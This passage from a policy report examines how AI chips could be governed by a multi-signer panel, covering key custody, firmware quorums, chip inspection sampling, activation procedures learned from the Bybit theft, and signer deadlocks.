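A key meant to be used for ten years will probably outlast its HSM. IANA has destroyed eight HSMs that it introduced between 2015 and 2022, and each lasted four and a half to about seven years. Replacing an HSM is routine as long as the manufacturer still sells and supports a compatible model.

That stopped being true in 2023. IANA generated a new KSK on 27 April and copied it to the second site in July. But the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, so the key would have outlasted the hardware's supported life. IANA abandoned the key unused, switched to HSMs from another manufacturer, Thales, and generated a replacement, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024. The change delayed the new key by about a year. IANA also had to revise its policy from requiring the highest security level under FIPS 140-2 to accepting the second-highest level under the newer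 FIPS 140-3.

Verisign had the same problem with its own key. Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, announced that Verisign would also move to Thales, because the maker of its KeyperPLUS HSMs was ending support. The two organisations had depended on one product line, and both now depend on Thales. If five governments each insisted on an HSM they trusted, they would probably end up with several makes. That would cost more, but a flaw or a discontinued model would be less likely to affect every signer at once.

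IANA published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new key after it has appeared there for 30 days, signed by the old key. KSK-2024 took over signing on 11 October 2026 as planned, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The old key had been in use for exactly eight years, although the original plan was to replace it after three.

The effects were small. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relayed ICANN's 15 October statement that it had completed the change and was assessing reports of some affected systems. A German newsletter, Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found no major disruption, though one administrator reported undelivered email on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system.

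One of the failures involved an ASUS router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested the router with the manufacturer's latest firmware and found that it held only the old public key, even though the new one had been public for 21 months. The router rejected genuine answers, so some websites and images would not load. A chip with an outdated signer list would likewise reject a genuine activation message.

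The router's owner wanted the fault fixed, but an AI chip's owner might not. Some systems miss updates even when their owners have no reason to avoid them. Wessels and Arends show that after about 500 days, just over 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted KSK-2024. If 5% of a million AI chips missed an update, those 50,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks, each running at an H100's peak rate.

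IANA could deal with unsupported HSMs by generating a new key, but a signer whose public key is permanent has to keep using the old one. The signer would need to move the private key into a new HSM, and many HSMs block transfers to other makes because a thief could steal the key the same way. If each signer has a spare public key in the chip, it is probably safer to keep the matching private key in an HSM of a different make. If one manufacturer ended support, the signer could then switch to the spare without exporting any keys.

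### Custody in five countries

The root key differs from a treaty panel's keys in a more basic way, because it is a single key that one organisation holds in one country. Its officers come from around the world, but the American government could seize both sites. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram the US Commerce Department published in 2008, shows an alternative then under consideration, in which several root key operators would each hold a share of the key. That would have been a much closer model for governments that want to keep their keys at home.

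If each of the five signers keeps its keys at home, most of IANA's arrangements have to be paid for five times. The table estimates the work for all five over a ten-year chip life, assuming one-off activation and arrangements like IANA's. The assumptions about staffing, rehearsals and equipment are rough guesses, informed by IANA's records where possible.

| Item | Assumption for each signer | Total for five signers over ten years |
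|---|---|---|
| Ceremonies | Two a year, one at each site, including key generation, rehearsals and equipment changes | 100 |
| Work on ceremonies | 13 people for three days each, including preparation and travel | 3,900 working days, or about 18 person-years |
| Permanent staff | Three people, not counting guards | 150 person-years |
| Equipment | Two HSMs and two backup devices at each of two sites, all replaced once | 80 devices |
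| Key custodians | 21 people, replaced as often as IANA's | 105 positions and about 80 replacements |
| Outside audits | One a year | 50 |

The replacement figure comes from IANA's list of representatives, which shows 16 changes in 21 positions between 2016 and 2025. All seven officers at the Virginia site changed between 2022 and 2025, so a panel should expect few of its original custodians to still be serving at the end. The permanent staff would have plenty of work between ceremonies. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists 16 supporting documents, on subjects from passwords to emergency key changes, and a committee reviews them every year.

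On these assumptions, permanent staff account for about nine-tenths of the labour. Holding four ceremonies a year instead of two would add only about 11% to the total, so a panel would save little by rehearsing less often.

The ten years also start again with each chip sold. If the manufacturer sold chips with the same signer list for four years, the signers would have to look after their keys for fourteen years. They would probably need a third set of equipment, bringing the total to 120 devices.

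## Checking that no single party can get round the shared control

Guarding the signers' keys achieves little if someone can make a chip act without their signatures. The easiest way is often to change the firmware that checks the signatures, because an ordinary device accepts any version that its manufacturer has signed. Suppose a chip needs signatures from three of five parties to turn on a meter, but one of the five, the chip's maker, can update the firmware on its own. The maker could override the other four by installing a version that needs only one signature, or one that ignores a properly signed command and leaves the meter off.

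Nobody appears to have ruled out that a single party could bypass the shared control on an AI chip. Published proposals describe methods for checking this, and simple arithmetic shows how much some of these methods could detect.

### The manufacturer's firmware key

A quorum's real size is the smallest number of parties who can change the chip's behaviour by any route. If activation needs three signers but a firmware update needs only one, the real quorum is one. Changing the signature check must therefore require at least the same quorum as activation, including any required mix of signers. The same applies to changing the signer list or the value of *k*. Davidad calls this "a quorum to change the quorum".

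*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that if the other parties do not trust the hardware's designer, a secure way to revoke keys appears necessary to stop the designer abusing its "usual authority to sign firmware updates". A manufacturer needs a working key in the factory to load and test firmware. Before selling the chip, it could blow a fuse that cancels this key for the checking firmware. The chip would then accept only updates to that firmware signed by the quorum. Inspectors could check that finished chips refuse such an update when only the manufacturer has signed it. This test would not reveal an undisclosed second key, so inspectors would also have to examine the design.

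| What someone could change | Who can usually change it | What the panel would need |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware that checks signatures | The manufacturer | The quorum's signatures on every update |
| The signer list or the value of *k* | Whoever controls updates or factory settings | At least the same quorum, and a test of every chip before sale |
| Test modes that the factory uses | The manufacturer | Proof that the factory has permanently disabled them |
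| Other firmware that can stop the chip | The manufacturer and its suppliers | Joint signatures, or publication of every version |
| The circuit itself | The designer and the factory | Design review and inspection of finished chips |

Joint control makes repairs slower. If a researcher finds a flaw in the check, a quorum of signers must examine and sign the fix before any chip can install it. Having each signer keep engineers on call to review urgent fixes would be safer than letting the manufacturer act alone in an emergency, because a chip has no way to verify that an emergency is real.

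The chip's other firmware is harder to deal with. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each Nvidia AI chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for management, security and data handling, and some of them can reach everything on the chip. A manufacturer locked out of the signature check could still use its ordinary key to add a new meter or off-switch to the firmware on these cores. FlexHEG's separate guarantee processor keeps the shared feature under the quorum's control, but it does not stop the manufacturer from building another such feature.

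The panel could insist on signing all firmware that can stop the chip. Chip makers would probably resist waiting for several governments to approve every bug fix. A weaker alternative is to make the manufacturer publish each version, with its hash, before chips will accept it. This would prevent the manufacturer from imposing a rule in secret, though it could still impose one alone.

### Open designs and joint review

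*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors have to check both that the finished chip matches the claimed design and that the design itself has no backdoors, meaning hidden ways to control the chip.

The second question is very hard to answer if the design is secret. AI chip makers guard their designs as trade secrets, but a guarantee processor could be small and simple enough to publish without revealing anything valuable about the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security modules would be adequate, because companies design them for less determined attackers, rush them to market, and often entangle them with other proprietary circuits. Buyers are usually poorly equipped to judge these modules. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in non-profit open projects, such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and the seL4 operating-system kernel, though these would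 need more money.

Publishing a design does not guarantee that reviewers will spot a subtle weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates random numbers using fixed constants. In 2007 two researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output, and reviewers could not tell from the published standard whether anyone had.

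The other standard, DES, dates from the 1970s. The NSA influenced some of its internal tables, and nobody explained the choices publicly, which caused almost twenty years of suspicion. In the 1990s it emerged that the tables made DES stronger, by protecting it against an attack that outside researchers had not known about. The agency had also favoured a shorter key, which did make DES weaker.

Aarne and Petrie therefore propose an international review in which the designers justify each choice against the alternatives. For example, if a circuit needs an arbitrary constant, the designers could take it from the digits of pi, so that nobody could have picked it for a hidden purpose. Some states might still accept only a design they had helped create from scratch. Starting again makes the most sense for the protective enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography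 and harder to verify mathematically.

For software, reviewers can ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Davidad points to HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make such proofs much less work. But a program that accepts commands from either the quorum or the manufacturer will pass if its specification allows this, so people from every bloc would still need to read the specification.

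### From the approved design to the finished chip

Reviewers read source code, but the chip runs a file compiled from it, so the signers need to check that the two correspond. They can do this if the firmware is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. To make it reproducible, programmers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. Each of the five signers could then compile the firmware on its own machines and sign only if the hash of its file matched the hash of the manufacturer's.

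The circuits need similar care. Aarne and Petrie suggest having an international body oversee the factory that makes the guarantee processors:

- The factory's machines would make only the approved design unless the body's representative authorised a change.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chance would determine which testing site each one went to.
- Cameras would monitor the site, along with one resident inspector from each major bloc.
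- Devices would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
- Customers would receive randomly chosen devices, so that nobody could steer a bad batch to a particular buyer.

They would also publish these procedures and pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting and monitoring chip factories as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year.

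Inspectors would also have to watch the point where the guarantee processor joins the AI chip. If a factory adds it as a separate part, someone could divert AI chips before that step and sell them without governance features. Putting both on the same piece of silicon would make this harder, but only the AI chip's manufacturer could do that, and it would probably take years. Owners could also tamper with chips after sale. O'Gara and colleagues consider this an open problem when attackers are well resourced. Ansari argues for making such tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible.

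### Taking apart a random sample

The most direct way to check a chip is to remove its layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the images with the approved design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample this way.

Suppose that 1% of a large production run has an altered circuit. A randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that *n* such chips are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, this has to be no more than 5%:

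*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

Inspectors would therefore need 299 chips. This number depends mainly on the share of chips that someone has altered, and it is almost the same for a run of 100,000 chips as for a run of a million. The table uses a run of a million. Its last column assumes that the altered chips escape metering and that each works at an H100's peak rate.

| Altered chips in a million | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time the altered chips would need for 10²⁶ operations |
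|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 29 | 12 days |
| 10,000 (1%) | 299 | Nearly 4 months |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | About 3 years |
| 100 (0.01%) | About 30,000 | About 32 years |

A sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered chips. That may be tolerable if the aim is to stop anyone from secretly training a very large AI model, because training one on 1,000 chips would take years. It is a bigger problem for an owner who fears sabotage, because one failed chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. A few deliberate failures might not stand out among the ordinary ones. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stoppages.

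Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, which they calculate would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. (Their footnote calls this the chance that none is sampled, but the formula gives the chance that at least one is.) Because imaging is expensive, they suggest that inspectors might fully image only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged 300 of every 1,000 sampled devices, the chance of catching the alteration by imaging would fall to 26%.

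*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers the worry that scanning could be too slow to catch alterations in time, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres wide. The cost seems manageable. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million, or 0.03% of the value of a million chips. If the guarantee processor were a separate part, inspectors could destroy only that part and keep the AI chip.

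The share of chips affected by a change to a mask can depend on the chip's size. A large AI chip fills most of a mask, so a change would appear in every chip printed from it, and inspectors might need to image only one. A mask for a small guarantee processor can hold about 100 copies if each measures 8 square millimetres, so altering one copy would affect about 1% of the output.

Even a perfect sample would miss some problems. A backdoor in the approved design would appear in both the images and the plans, so comparing them would not reveal it. Keys and settings that the factory writes into fuses can differ from chip to chip, so someone would have to read them electronically on every chip. Petrie's proposal to build the public keys into the circuit would help, because any sampled chip would show the keys shared by all chips made from the same masks. Inspecting the sample also would not reveal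 changes made after the inspectors took it.

The calculation assumes that imaging always reveals an alteration. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need 598 chips instead of 299. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves after production. A manufacturer who knew which chips they would take could make sure those were unaltered. If inspectors found an altered chip, they would not know which others were affected and might have to hold back the whole run.

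### Two processors that have to agree

Rival blocs may never fully trust one design or one factory. For this case, Aarne and Petrie propose fitting each device with two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

Suppose bloc A hides a command in its processor that turns on licensing without a quorum. When A sends the command, its processor shows licensing as on, but B's still shows it as off. The outputs differ, so the device locks. Neither bloc could secretly activate or weaken a feature on its own. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they did not expect A and B to collude.

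But either bloc could still stop the chip by making its processor disagree. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that using several suppliers may make this kind of sabotage more likely, and also describes a version with three processors in which the majority decides. Choosing between two and three processors is like choosing between a 2-of-2 and a 2-of-3 rule for signers. A third processor also reduces the number of devices that lock because of ordinary faults. If each processor had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, about 20,000 out of a million two-processor devices would lock, compared with about 300 out of a million three-processor devices.

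Aarne and Petrie roughly estimate that a second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. On a $30,000 chip, the overhead would rise from $1,500 to $3,000. *Technical Options* gives guesses for how much overhead developers would tolerate: 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. Matching processors would therefore need strong political backing.

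Both blocs also have to trust whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They leave the details of the comparison open. A mistake in the shared specification would affect both processors in the same way, so the comparison would not detect it.

A cheaper arrangement would have each bloc supply parts for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the enclosure. Bloc A would have a strong incentive to build one that B could not open, and B could stop A from exploiting any flaw left in it by keeping A away from the chips. They reject the arrangement for the guarantee processor, because A could plant a flaw in the operating-licence mechanism and use it to restrict B's chips in unexpected ways. Keeping A's staff out of the building would not prevent this, since the processor has to accept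 licences and updates from outside.

Today's market is close to the arrangement they reject, since Nvidia also designs the security processors inside the chips that it sells abroad.

### The objection to any built-in switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. According to Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*, the regulator asked for an explanation and proof. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts' statements that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. China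 also wants to promote its own chip makers, so security may not have been the only reason. Even so, proposals in Washington had given Beijing grounds to question the chips, although Nvidia said they had no remote shutdown switch.

Nvidia argued against kill switches that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It says they would create a risk from hackers and make customers lose trust in American technology. It calls such a switch a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that users cannot control, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. The company cites the Clipper chip as a warning, and contrasts kill switches with optional monitoring software that customers knowingly install.

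Supporters of shared control can reply that much of this argument concerns secret switches with one operator. In the statement's words, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," but a dormant feature under a quorum would be in the published design and the sales contract. Davidad's requirements for flexHEG rule out covert surveillance, whatever later updates contain, and secret shutdowns. Design review and shared signatures are based on independent validation and several layers of defence, both of which Nvidia itself recommends. Clipper's design was not open, because the government kept its encryption algorithm classified, and its key-holders were not independent of the White House.

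Nvidia's statement also does not mention that the company's firmware key already gives it power over chips it has sold. A quorum that controlled firmware updates would reduce that power. Outsiders cannot confirm that a proprietary design has no hidden switch. The contrast with optional software is also weaker now that Nvidia is making its monitoring service compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

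This reply deals well with secrecy and with the danger of a single stolen or misused key, provided the panel carries out the checks. It only partly answers the worry about hackers. An open, carefully verified circuit should have fewer flaws, but any that remained would be present in every chip, and an attacker could exploit them to stop all the chips through a licensing feature. The danger is much smaller for a meter or an attestation feature that cannot stop work.

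Requiring several parties' signatures does not remove the objection about user control. A car owner might be glad that the dealer needs two other people's consent to brake the car remotely, and still prefer a car that can't be braked remotely at all. If owners could refuse a governance feature, it would not restrain those who most needed restraining, so its supporters have to defend the loss of control on other grounds, such as the risks of unregulated AI.

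Whether the reply would satisfy China depends on who takes part. If Washington chose the mechanism and an American company designed and signed it, announcing the switch would confirm the regulator's suspicion. China would have more reason to accept it if Chinese engineers had reviewed the design, taken chips apart and perhaps supplied one of two matching processors, and if activation needed signatures from outside the United States. This would require Nvidia to open part of its hardware to inspection and give up sole control of the firmware that enforces the quorum.

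## Carrying out an activation and showing that it was authorised

A panel that controls the signature check needs an agreed procedure for using it. Nobody appears to have activated a governance feature on AI chips through such a panel, and the flexHEG reports describe only parts of the process. Research on public logs fills some of the gaps, as does experience with cryptocurrency, where groups already approve large payments by joint signature and thieves have tricked signers into approving fraudulent ones.

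### From a trigger to a published proposal

The panel has to decide when it may act. It could name a trigger in advance, such as inspectors finding an unreported training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners would then know what to expect, and signers would find it harder to use activation as a weapon in a trade dispute. But nobody can foresee every emergency, and a developer could stay just below a published threshold. As a compromise, the trigger could start the activation procedure without deciding its outcome, and four of five signers could start it for any other reason.

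The panel would then publish its reasons, the firmware's source code and the exact message it proposes to sign. This would let owners and outside researchers look for mistakes, but it would also give attackers time to look for flaws in the meter. Davidad wants policies disclosed but would let them include some confidential data, such as material used in security evaluations. The activation message contains nothing that needs to be secret.

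Each signer then compiles the firmware, compares its hash with the manufacturer's, and checks that the message does what the published text describes. Signers of cryptocurrency transactions have failed at this last check.

### How signers can approve the wrong thing

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion during a routine transfer from a wallet that needed several people's approval. The signers had approved what looked like the expected transfer. Bybit (2025) announced the same day that the attack had "masked the signing interface". The thieves were North Korean, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

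Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how attackers took over the computer of a developer who worked on Safe, the software Bybit used to collect signatures, and altered the web page that displayed transactions. The page showed an ordinary transfer while the signers' hardware wallets (small devices that store private keys and sign with them) received a different instruction. The signers approved it without checking the full details on those devices. Bybit later announced that investigators had found no sign of a break-in at the exchange itself. The company has finished its own review but will not publish the full findings, because technical details could help other attackers, according to EconoTimes' *Bybit Completes About $1.4 Billion Hack Review, Keeps Findings Private* (2026).

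The signatures were genuine, and more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, make the general point that a quorum can endorse a malicious request if every member trusts one compromised approval service. The calculation is the same as for stolen keys. If attackers have a 5% chance of compromising any one checking system, their chance of deceiving at least three of five signers is 0.12% when each signer uses a separate system and 5% when all five share one.

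In October 2026, attackers stole even more, about $6.3 billion, from the exchange Binance. According to Syed and colleagues, the company's early findings included no evidence of leaked private keys. *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the attackers may have entered through a software engineer's laptop and then approved withdrawals from inside.

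Signers of an activation message could make the same mistake as Bybit's signers. They might believe they were turning on a meter in one chip model when the message turned on licensing in every model, and the two messages might differ by only a few characters. According to *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, the most important change in the Bybit theft was to a single number, from 0 to 1, which let the attackers' code run with the wallet's own powers.

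### Separate devices and separately written software

Trail of Bits lists the failure to check on a separate device as one of the theft's immediate causes. Security Alliance's *Verifying Multisig Transactions* advises each signer to recompute the hash with an independent program and compare it with the one on the hardware wallet's screen. A later Security Alliance draft requires at least two independent devices and two separate communication channels.

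A panel could adapt this advice as follows:

1. Each signer receives the agreed text from its own representative, and the message file through a different channel.
2. An offline computer decodes the file and displays every field in words.
3. A second computer of a different make does the same, using software that a different team wrote.
4. Officials compare both displays with the agreed text. They stop if anything differs or if either program finds a field it cannot interpret.
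5. Staff check that both computers and the signing device show the same hash, and only then sign.

Each government should have its own decoding software, written from the published message format. Five programs would cost more than one, and bugs would sometimes make them disagree about a correct message. But such a false alarm would only delay activation, which is usually less harmful than signing the wrong message.

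People are poor at this kind of checking. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) observes that wallets often show them only fragments of what a signature authorises. A contributor to *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a forum debate after the Bybit theft, argues that people will overlook a changed address or an extra zero even when the description is in plain English. The contributor suggests that signing devices display their data as a QR code so that another machine can read and check it.

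Trail of Bits considers careful cross-checking unrealistic for ordinary users because it takes several minutes per transaction, but a panel that signs only a few messages a year can spare that time.

The agreed text needs as much protection as the message. Syed and colleagues built a prototype that compares each payment with a separate record of what the customer asked for. In tests on artificial data, it rejected all 1,200 invalid requests. But malicious requests passed when they deliberately compromised the source of the customer records. Similarly, an attacker who could alter both the message and the signers' copies of the agreed text would defeat all five steps.

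### How long to wait

A long wait between publication and activation protects owners by giving them time to look for faults, go to court or persuade a signer to change its mind. It also gives a signer acting under threat time to alert others. But the feature stays off during the wait, so a developer who expects metering could hurry to finish a large training run. The table shows how much computation 100,000 chips could do in that time, each running at an H100's peak rate.

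| Waiting period | Operations before metering starts | What owners could realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 × 10²² | Almost nothing |
| 1 day | 9 × 10²⁴ | Save their work |
| 1 week | 6 × 10²⁵ | Test the firmware on spare chips |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Commission a review and go to court |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | Lobby for a change in the law |

Davidad's ten-minute updates would leave owners no time to object. A panel could have two routes for activating a feature. The normal route might require three of five signatures and a 30-day wait, while the emergency route might require four signatures and a one-day wait. Anyone who wanted to abuse the system would choose the faster route, so an emergency activation should lapse after 30 days unless the panel confirms it through the normal route. The panel could write, publish and test emergency messages in advance but leave them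 unsigned, so that in a crisis it would only have to decide whether to sign.

The right balance depends on the feature. Owners most need a long wait before licensing is switched on, because it could stop their data centres, but licensing is also the feature most likely to be needed in an emergency.

The panel could sign at the start of the wait, which would show owners who supports the activation, but nobody can recall a signature once it has been released. Syed and colleagues note that revoking permission prevents new signatures but does not erase old ones. Signing at the end of the wait is safer, although three signers in a hurry could then skip the wait unless the chips enforced it.

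### A public log that chips can check

Chips could enforce the wait using a public log that anyone can read and that its operator can only add to. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old record would alter every later hash. The panel would log the proposed message when the wait began and the signatures when it ended. A chip would accept the message only with proof of both records, dated at least 30 days apart. It could compare the two dates without a clock of its own.

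This would also help against a deception like the one at Bybit. If an attacker tricked the signers into signing a different message, chips would reject it unless the attacker had logged it 30 days earlier, which would give the public a month to notice.

Web browsers can already do something similar by rejecting a website's certificate, a signed file that confirms the site's identity, if it is missing from public logs, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems. *Contour* (2017), a proposal for logging software updates, cites a growing number of cases in which attackers sent devices malicious software signed with genuine keys.

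The log's operator might show chips one version of the log and the public another. An offline chip cannot compare the two, and *Contour* warns that a malicious update could disable the comparison even on connected devices. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) offers a possible solution, in which independent witnesses check each record's date, number and link to the previous record before adding their own signatures. A chip could require signatures from five of nine witnesses, such as universities in different countries.

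The witnesses would only confirm publication, but any five of the nine could block an activation by refusing. They would also delay activation in an emergency. As *SoK* points out, a log cannot establish that its entries are true. It could prove that the panel had announced a trigger, but not that the triggering event had happened.

### Proving who signed and who did not

If the chips use a signature list, the log shows which signers approved the message. Proving that a signer did not sign something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the signer's private key. For a signer with arrangements like IANA's, the evidence would have to cover several HSMs and backups at two sites, as well as any undeclared copy.

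Requiring publication makes this less of a problem. A government might secretly sign a message and give it to an ally, but the ally's chips would reject it unless it appeared in the log. Other governments would not need to prove that no hidden signatures existed. They would still have to trust that fewer than five witnesses were helping to fake a record.

### Delivery and a trial

The signatures and log records travel with the message, so even an isolated data centre can receive everything its chips need through a one-way link. Confirming the activation is harder because the chips' attestations have to leave the data centre. An inspector could collect them on a disk, but some operators might refuse to let any data leave. The panel would then have to treat those operators' chips as unmetered or send inspectors inside.

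Before activating the feature across the whole fleet, the panel should try it on a small group of chips. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. A trial on 3,000 chips would have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects one chip in a thousand.

Testing on a random sample of chips would represent the fleet best, but it would impose untested firmware on some owners and meter them before their competitors. Using volunteers would avoid this unfairness, although a trial on small clusters might miss a fault that appears only when tens of thousands of chips work together. The trial needs its own signed message listing the chips by identity number. Chips could accept this message without the 30-day wait if their owner had also signed it, so the trial could run during the waiting period. Since nobody can recall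 a signed message, the panel should not sign the fleet-wide one until the trial is over.

### Owners who install late

After delivery, each chip can attest to the firmware version it runs and the latest activation message it has accepted. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary installation sufficient if the hardware is only meant to support credible claims about how owners use their chips, because each attestation identifies the rules in force. Voluntary installation would not be enough if everyone had to follow the new rules.

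Every state has a reason to let the others install the new rules first. Rollback protection stops owners from returning to old firmware, so a state that secretly waited until the others had installed the rules would be the only one still able to break them, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

A common start date would weaken this incentive. If the message set metering to begin several weeks after its release, owners would lose nothing by installing it early. After the start date, governments could use missing attestations to identify which known chips were late and penalise their owners. This would not work for chips that an owner had reported as lost.

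Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum firmware version in each periodic licence, which could close this gap. For a dormant feature, the licence should also specify the activation message, because a chip could have the latest firmware with its meter still off. Owners could then delay only until their current licence ran out. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work. Aarne and Petrie's version puts the expiry date in the firmware itself. They suggest a period of about one month at first, so that owners install bug fixes quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable.

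This arrangement turns a one-off activation into a standing authorisation, because the chips stop working if the signers refuse to renew the licences. The manufacturer also has to build in the licence requirement before sale. Otherwise, an owner avoiding the activation message could also avoid the message that introduced licensing.

### A worked example

Suppose the five signers are blocs A, B and C, a regulator and a manufacturer, and any three of them together can activate metering in a million chips of model X. An activation might go as follows.

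| Date in 2027 | What happens | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Inspectors report an undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations, which is the agreed trigger | The inspectors' report |
| 8 June | The panel publishes its reasons, the firmware and a draft message | The first log record |
| 17 June | C's decoding software shows that the draft would activate every model, not just model X | C's published objection |
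| 22 June | The panel publishes a corrected message, and a new 30-day wait begins | A log record with the new hash |
| 1 July | A, B and the regulator sign a trial message for 3,000 volunteered chips | Their signatures in the log |
| 15 July | The trial ends without unusual failures | Attestations and fault reports from the volunteers |
| 22 July | A, B and the regulator sign the fleet-wide message, C refuses and the manufacturer abstains | Three signatures in the log |
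| 1 September | Metering starts, with 930,000 chips attesting that they have the message | Attestations |
| 1 October | The number of attesting chips reaches 970,000 | Attestations |

The process takes 92 days from the trigger to the start of metering. In that time a cluster of 100,000 chips could do about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, eight times the amount that triggered the procedure. Under the emergency route, metering could have started within days, but C might not have had time to find the mistake.

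By 1 October, 30,000 chips are still not attesting. Running together at an H100's peak rate, they could do 10²⁶ unmetered operations in 39 days. The panel can ask governments to penalise the registered owners, but under a one-off activation it cannot make the chips install the message.

Suppose instead that the chips had needed 90-day licences since they were sold, and that every licence issued from 1 September required the new message. An owner who renewed on 31 August could run without a meter until 29 November, long enough for the 30,000 chips to do 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. With one-week licences, they could do only 1.8 × 10²⁵. But if each licence also needed three of the five signatures, any three signers could stop all one million chips within a week by refusing to sign.

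## When the signers disagree

Signers may refuse to renew a chip's authorisation, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with safety. Disagreements can lead to two kinds of deadlock. In an activation deadlock, the panel never turns on a feature that the world needs. In a renewal deadlock, running chips stop because too few signers will renew their authorisation. No panel seems to have faced either deadlock with AI chips, so the evidence consists of some arithmetic and published designs, mainly the third flexHEG report by Aarne and Petrie.

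### Who gains from a deadlock

An activation deadlock benefits anyone who is doing well while the feature is off. This could be a developer halfway through a large training run, a state that leads in AI, or a manufacturer that expects the feature to reduce its sales. Asking for another review serves them as well as opposing the feature, because the chips keep running without it in the meantime.

Suppose three blocs own a million chips between them, and all three must sign every fleet-wide renewal. A deadlock would do the most harm to whoever depends most on the chips. It would give bargaining power to signers with less to lose, and it would suit people who want AI development to pause.

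| Bloc that refuses | Its own chips that stop | Other blocs' chips that stop | Others' chips stopped for each of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.7 |
| B | 300,000 | 700,000 | 2.3 |
| C | 100,000 | 900,000 | 9 |

C owns the fewest chips, so it has the least to lose by threatening the others. It would have even less to lose if it also had many chips outside the scheme, such as older models.

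A signer may also fail to answer. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signer among the open questions about multi-party control. Chips that need renewals have to treat silence as a refusal. If they stopped only when a signer sent a refusal, an owner could block it like any other stop signal.

Long licences give signers more time to settle a dispute, but that time may be cut short if a chip loses power. In Petrie's off-switch design, a power loss resets the remaining allowance in every security block to zero. A data centre that had to restart its chips during a dispute would need new licences immediately, even if the old ones had days left.

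### Extending the old rules

In the basic flexHEG configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose, every approver must sign a new ruleset, and a device locks if its current ruleset expires before they have all signed. Each ruleset sets its own lifetime, so the approvers can choose shorter lifetimes if AI starts to develop faster.

If every approver must sign the next ruleset before the current one expires, any one of them could refuse and demand concessions as the deadline approaches. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller share of the approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the current ruleset.

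Suppose blocs A, B and C must all sign each new ruleset, rulesets last three months, and any two blocs can extend the current one. Ruleset 7 expires on 31 March. A and B propose ruleset 8, which lowers the limit on training runs, but C refuses to sign unless they share their AI technology. Without extensions, all the chips would lock on 1 April, and A and B might give in to avoid that. With extensions, A and B can keep ruleset 7 in force until 30 June. C can keep refusing every quarter, but it can no longer threaten to stop the chips.

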